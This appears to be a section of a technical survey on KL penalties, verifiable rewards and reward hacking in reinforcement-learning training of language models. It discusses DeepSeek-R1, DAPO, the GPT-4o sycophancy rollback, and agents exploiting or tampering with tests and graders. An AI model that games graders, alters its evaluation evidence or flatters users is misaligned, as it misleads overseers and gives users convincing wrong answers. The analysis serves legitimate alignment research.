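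Disagreement between reward models is a natural measure of uncertainty, but earlier tests found it almost unrelated to gold scores on ordinary responses, and it stays low when all the models make the same mistake. Chi-squared divergence measures how far the policy has moved beyond the reward model's data without a second model, but it is hard to estimate. In the example of a trick that went from one in a million to 1% of responses, a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of not including the trick, in which case the estimated divergence is about zero instead of 100.

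If a developer knew the correlation between proxy and true reward, they could stop training when the lower bound of Laidlaw and colleagues reached its maximum. In the Gaussian case with a correlation of 0.9, this would happen before 1.4 nats, so the rule would be safe but would leave most of a 10-nat budget unused.

A stopping signal needs to be more precise when true reward falls sharply after the peak. Under the 2022 reinforcement learning law, stopping at half or nearly twice the best KL loses only about 5% of the gain, so even a rough signal would be useful. In the loophole experiment, ordinary training lost more than 60% of its peak reward by the end of the first pass through the data, so a late warning would have been almost useless. Neither experiment tested a complete stopping rule on new runs, so neither shows how often these signals miss the peak or raise a false alarm.

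## Verifiable rewards and errors in the ground truth

Developers have to find the peak because the reward model is wrong about some responses. For certain tasks, they can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests. Researchers call the result a verifiable reward. Since early 2025, several teams have trained reasoning models on such rewards for thousands of steps, with a very weak KL penalty or none, and accuracy on new problems kept rising. But a checking program is still a proxy for what people want, and so are the human judgements behind a gold model.

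### Replacing the reward model with a program

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained language model without supervised fine-tuning. The reward gave equal weight to two checks. The first matched the final answer with the known solution or ran code on test cases. The second checked that the response put its reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

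They used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken substantial compute and complicated the training pipeline. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

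If a checker is always right, proxy reward and true reward are the same, so weakening the KL penalty should not lower true reward. The reward also has a maximum. Guo and colleagues trained with GRPO, in which a prompt contributes no reward gradient once every response in its group is correct. A learned reward model, by contrast, can keep giving higher scores to increasingly strange responses.

Higher accuracy doesn't by itself require much KL. Suppose the original model had a 15.6% chance of solving every question. Raising that to 77.9% takes only 0.96 nats if the relative probabilities among correct responses, and among incorrect ones, stay the same. Questions the original model rarely solved can require more. Going from solving a question once in a million tries to always solving it takes 13.8 nats on that question. Reasoning models probably move much further than either figure, because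 training also changes how they write. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, for example, grew steadily longer during training, with hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Keeping, resetting or dropping the KL penalty

| Recipe | KL penalty weight | Reference policy | Extent of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | replaced every 400 steps | 10,400 steps |
| *DAPO* | none | none | half the steps of a comparable DeepSeek run |
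| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | replaced when scores fell or levelled off | eight runs, about 16,000 GPU-hours |

Guo and colleagues kept a KL penalty but gave it a weight of only 0.001, so a KL of 100 nats results in a penalty of 0.1 points, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer before GRPO rescales that reward. They also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, because thousands of training steps can take a policy far from its starting point. They point out that the usual PPO penalty applies to the cumulative KL of the response, so it may discourage the longer reasoning that training is supposed to develop.

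Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped the KL penalty in *DAPO* (2025). They considered it unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning can diverge greatly from its initial version, whereas RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Its AIME accuracy rose from near zero to 50%, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's training of the same base model. *UloRL* (2025), a later training method for very long responses, also omits the penalty.

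That result doesn't show how much removing the penalty helped. An ordinary GRPO run reached 30%, and the breakdown of the other 20 points lists five changes, none of which is removing the penalty. The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping prompts that the policy always or never solved.

*DAPO* still clips each update, which limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can move over many rounds. If a token has a probability of 1%, clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 1.28% in one round of sampling and updating. But the next round starts from the new probability, so 19 rounds could in principle take the token from 1% to near certainty.

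In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) disagree, arguing that the case against the penalty mostly applies to pretrained models without fine-tuning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. Without a penalty, GRPO soon made the model's responses too uniform. A penalty with a weight of 0.0001 reduced this, as did the wider clipping range from *DAPO*, and the team used both.

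The main purpose of the penalty was therefore to help keep the policy exploring, which is not its main purpose in RLHF. GRPO gets very little training signal from a group of nearly identical responses. The NVIDIA researchers also wanted the penalty to limit overfitting to spurious rewards, but their comparison of settings concerns the variety of responses, not reward errors.

They found that the KL term could dominate the loss as training continued, shrinking the policy's updates. This is surprising at so low a weight. The k3 estimator in their loss may explain it, because it can give an enormous value for a single token that the policy has made very unlikely. When scores fell or levelled off, they made the current policy the new reference and cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier gradients. Extending the first run caused a sharp drop on programming problems, and training recovered after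 such a reset. The recovery can't be credited to the new reference policy alone, because the optimizer was reset too and the team sometimes added data or altered settings at the same time. The drop also shows that a verifiable reward doesn't guarantee steady progress.

### Whether these runs passed ten nats

The KL divergence in these recipes is measured from a reference policy that is periodically replaced, not from the original model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's penalty measured distance from a policy at most 400 steps old, and NVIDIA's measurement returned to zero at each reset. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages of 400. At one nat per stage, the total would be 26 nats if KL adds up across stages, or 676 nats if its square root does. Choosing between these figures requires comparing the final policy with the original one.

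Response length matters too, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per response for most of its training and 65,536 after step 8,200. With responses that long, the final policy is very likely more than 10 nats from the initial one, but that distance wouldn't be comparable with the old limit.

These runs are better evidence that the limit stopped mattering for the tasks they covered. The developers did not cap total distance, and accuracy on new competition problems rose to several times its initial level. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's true accuracy reached 77.9% after thousands of steps, whereas gold reward often peaked after a few hundred in training against learned judges.

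This evidence is limited because AIME scores, like the training reward, depend on whether the final answer matches the known one. A response that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets full marks in both. The test can therefore show that the policy isn't just memorizing its training problems, but not that its reasoning is sound.

### What a checker leaves out

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and neither part of its reward discouraged this. When Guo and colleagues trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The new reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The NVIDIA model's responses suddenly became much longer in the third run because it repeated its answers and failed to stop, so the team added a penalty for responses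 that didn't end properly.

Some checks cover only a small part of the request. In NVIDIA's instruction-following data, a prompt might ask for a three-paragraph essay about machine learning. A program can count the paragraphs but can't measure the essay's quality. Wang and colleagues argue that verifiable rewards are narrow in this way even for mathematics and code. A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on the steps that led to it, which can encourage guessing, invented reasoning and misuse of tools. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a blind guess would have received full reward 12.5% to 25% of the time. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

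Checkers also reject good answers. NVIDIA's starting model did badly even on simple arithmetic puzzles, largely because it put its answers in a box instead of the required tags. After training, it solved the easier ones with high accuracy. Logic puzzles improved most, by 54.8 points, but some of that gain came from learning where to write the answer. *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, since a program can misread a fraction with a square root in it. It also found that responses cut off at the length limit were marked wrong even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring all cut-off responses in training raised AIME accuracy from 30% to 36%.

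How much harm a false acceptance does depends on how often the policy can solve the problem honestly. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a certain kind of wrong answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective keeps responses with equal reward in their original proportions, so full optimization gives these results:

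| Problem | Correct at first | Wrong but accepted at first | Correct after optimization | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 1.6 |
| Hard | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.9 |

After optimization, the checker accepts every response on both problems, but nearly all of these responses are correct on the easy problem and nearly all are wrong on the hard one. Accuracy doesn't fall on either problem, which is an advantage over a reward model that gives its highest scores to the responses it misjudges most. The result can still be worse for users, for example if the policy used to respond that it couldn't solve the hard problem and now gives a convincing wrong answer. Results may also be worse in real training than in this calculation, because training tends to reinforce whichever accepted response it finds first.

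Developers therefore need the most reliable checkers for the problems their model finds hardest. The original tests for programming problems from two competition websites weren't public, so Guo and colleagues had a language model write new ones. They used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, then kept tests that exposed errors in known incorrect submissions. This is a sensible measure of coverage, but it applies to mistakes that earlier programmers made. A policy under training can make different mistakes, and the training rewards any that pass the tests.

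The answer key can be wrong too. NVIDIA's science problems came from a dataset of 274,000 automatically extracted problems and solutions. The researchers removed problems without a usable answer, then kept only those where GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1's response agreed with the dataset's answer, which left about 25,000. The filter must have removed many faulty answers, along with difficult problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, but it could not remove errors that DeepSeek-R1 shared with the dataset.

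These shared errors are the most likely to affect training. If the key is wrong and the policy gives the same wrong answer once in a thousand tries, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing it. Usually every response is marked wrong, so the policy learns nothing from the question. If the key contains a common mistake that the policy makes 20% of the time, the chance that the group contains it is 97%, and training repeatedly reinforces the mistake.

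### Exploited tests and graders

Deng and colleagues' experiment with a planted loophole provides controlled evidence that a policy can exploit an automatic check, and that true reward can rise and then fall even without a learned reward model.

Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that the same problem appears in current systems when developers scale up reinforcement learning on verifiable and agentic tasks, where models exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. An agent in a software environment may be able to affect the tests, logs or tools that supply its reward. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate level of reward hacking from exploiting a judge's taste, because the policy changes the evidence used to evaluate it. A more accurate answer key can't prevent this, so developers have to prevent the policy from tampering with the checker.

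A fully automatic reward can also measure the wrong thing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. A program calculated the reward from the length of the response and the number of citations and legal terms in it, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The researchers recorded correctness separately, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

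The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 over 476 training steps, while the true reward stayed close to zero. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The average true reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.035, because wrong answers also fell, from 40% of responses to 3.7%. A model that had nearly stopped answering therefore scored almost the same as one that answered at about the level of chance. Even a true reward based on known answers can be misleading if it puts too little value on giving an answer.

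The cause of the collapse is uncertain. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but responses were capped at 256 tokens and the answer was supposed to come last. Responses grew until they reached the cap, so the answer may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell this apart from a learned tendency not to answer, and they ran the experiment with only one random seed. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but that figure is based on about 35 answers.

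They logged KL at three early points. Between steps 15 and 45, it rose from 0.0009 to 0.007, and accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. Even if these KL values are averages per token, the total for a response of 136 to 256 tokens would have been only about one or two nats by step 45. A limit of 10 nats would not have prevented the drop in accuracy, which began almost immediately because the reward was so weakly related to the right answer.

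The questions in this experiment had known answers, so a checker could have rewarded correctness, but a small reward would not have been enough. A bare correct answer scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while the policy's responses averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training, so a short correct answer would have needed a bonus of more than about 2 points to outscore them. Sahoo and Shenk also tested a check on whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names they extracted from one set of the trained model's responses passed, but the check doesn't test whether the cases exist, which would require searching a legal database.

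### Errors in human judgement

When no program can check an answer, developers rely on human judgments, which can be wrong in consistent ways. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that praised and agreed with users excessively. OpenAI withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, the update had added a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. The update did well on standard benchmarks, and users in a trial preferred it. Expert testers reported that something felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

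The reward model may have predicted users' ratings quite well. The problem was that users often approve of agreement, so predicting their approval better would not have fixed it. The trial couldn't reveal it either, because it relied on the same kind of approval.

A small bias in ratings can greatly change a policy's behavior. Suppose users describe a flawed plan, and the reference policy criticizes it 70% of the time and praises it 30%. Raters who compare the two responses choose the praise 60% of the time. With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns this preference exactly and scores praise 0.41 points higher. At the KL penalty weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, fully optimizing the policy multiplies the odds of praise by about 3,300, so it praises the plan 99.9% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 1.2 nats. Raters prefer the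 optimized policy to the reference policy in 57% of comparisons, although it almost never tells users what is wrong with their plans.

No experiment with a gold model can detect an error of this kind. Write the gold reward as

$$G=V+B$$

where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $B$ is whatever the labels reward beyond quality, such as flattery. The experiment records proxy rewards, gold rewards and KL divergences. Those records would be exactly the same if $B$ were zero and $G$ were true quality. Nothing calculated from them can therefore distinguish a sound set of labels from a biased one. A larger gold model, or one trained on more comparisons, comes closer to the labels and keeps $B$. In the example of the flawed plan, gold reward would rise throughout training and the KL budget would appear to have no limit.

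Gold-model experiments are still useful for studying errors in the proxy that the gold model doesn't share. But Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the preference data are an incomplete record of what people want.

Judgements by language models have the same weakness. To train the reward model for helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues collected preferences from another DeepSeek model, using the judging instructions of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The final stage of training, which included this reward, raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. A different model, GPT-4, judged the benchmark, but any flaw in the shared instructions would have affected both the reward and the test. The developers did balance the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses to limit length bias.

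Human votes also respond strongly to style. Lambert describes how Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Chatbot Arena in April 2025. This version wrote long, very enthusiastic answers full of emoji and took second place. The version Meta released had a plainer tone and later ranked far lower. A preference for style can be reasonable, and Lambert argues that style has real value for readers, but votes don't separate the part of an answer's appeal that helps the reader from the part that doesn't.

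To measure $B$, developers need evidence from outside the labels. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers provided some, and a test of how often the model endorsed false claims would have provided more. Developers could also use verifiable tasks, asking raters to judge the policy's answers to questions whose solutions the developers know but the raters don't, before and after training on the raters' approval. If approval of wrong answers rises, the policy has become better at persuading the raters. This test measures the error only on questions with checkable answers, and people may be easier or harder to mislead on the questions where developers most depend on their judgment.

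### Checker coverage and the KL budget

Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass human ability on any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however hard the task is for people. Wang and colleagues see verifiable rewards as another case of reducing a complex goal to a simple score, with the same basic instability as learned rewards. The long training runs support the first view for final answers to closed problems, since developers with a dependable answer key did not have to limit KL to keep accuracy rising. The runs don't refute the second view, because the checkers did not measure readable reasoning, honest effort or essay quality, and the developers had to add separate rewards or penalties whenever one of these went visibly wrong.

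Where a checker applies, it helps to know which bad responses it accepts and how common they are compared with good ones. KL divergence doesn't measure either. Developers could regularly sample accepted responses from the current policy, mainly on problems it used to fail, and have experts examine them. A rising share of bad responses would show that the policy had reached the limits of the checker's coverage, whatever its KL divergence from the original model.

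Many tasks have no checker to examine for errors. DeepSeek's developers say that a dependable reward is hard to build for writing, for example, and they regard large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem. Their training schedule reflects this difficulty. They introduced preference rewards only after rule-based training and fine-tuning had established the model's reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400, because Guo and colleagues had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. They had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for 26 times as long as those 400 steps.
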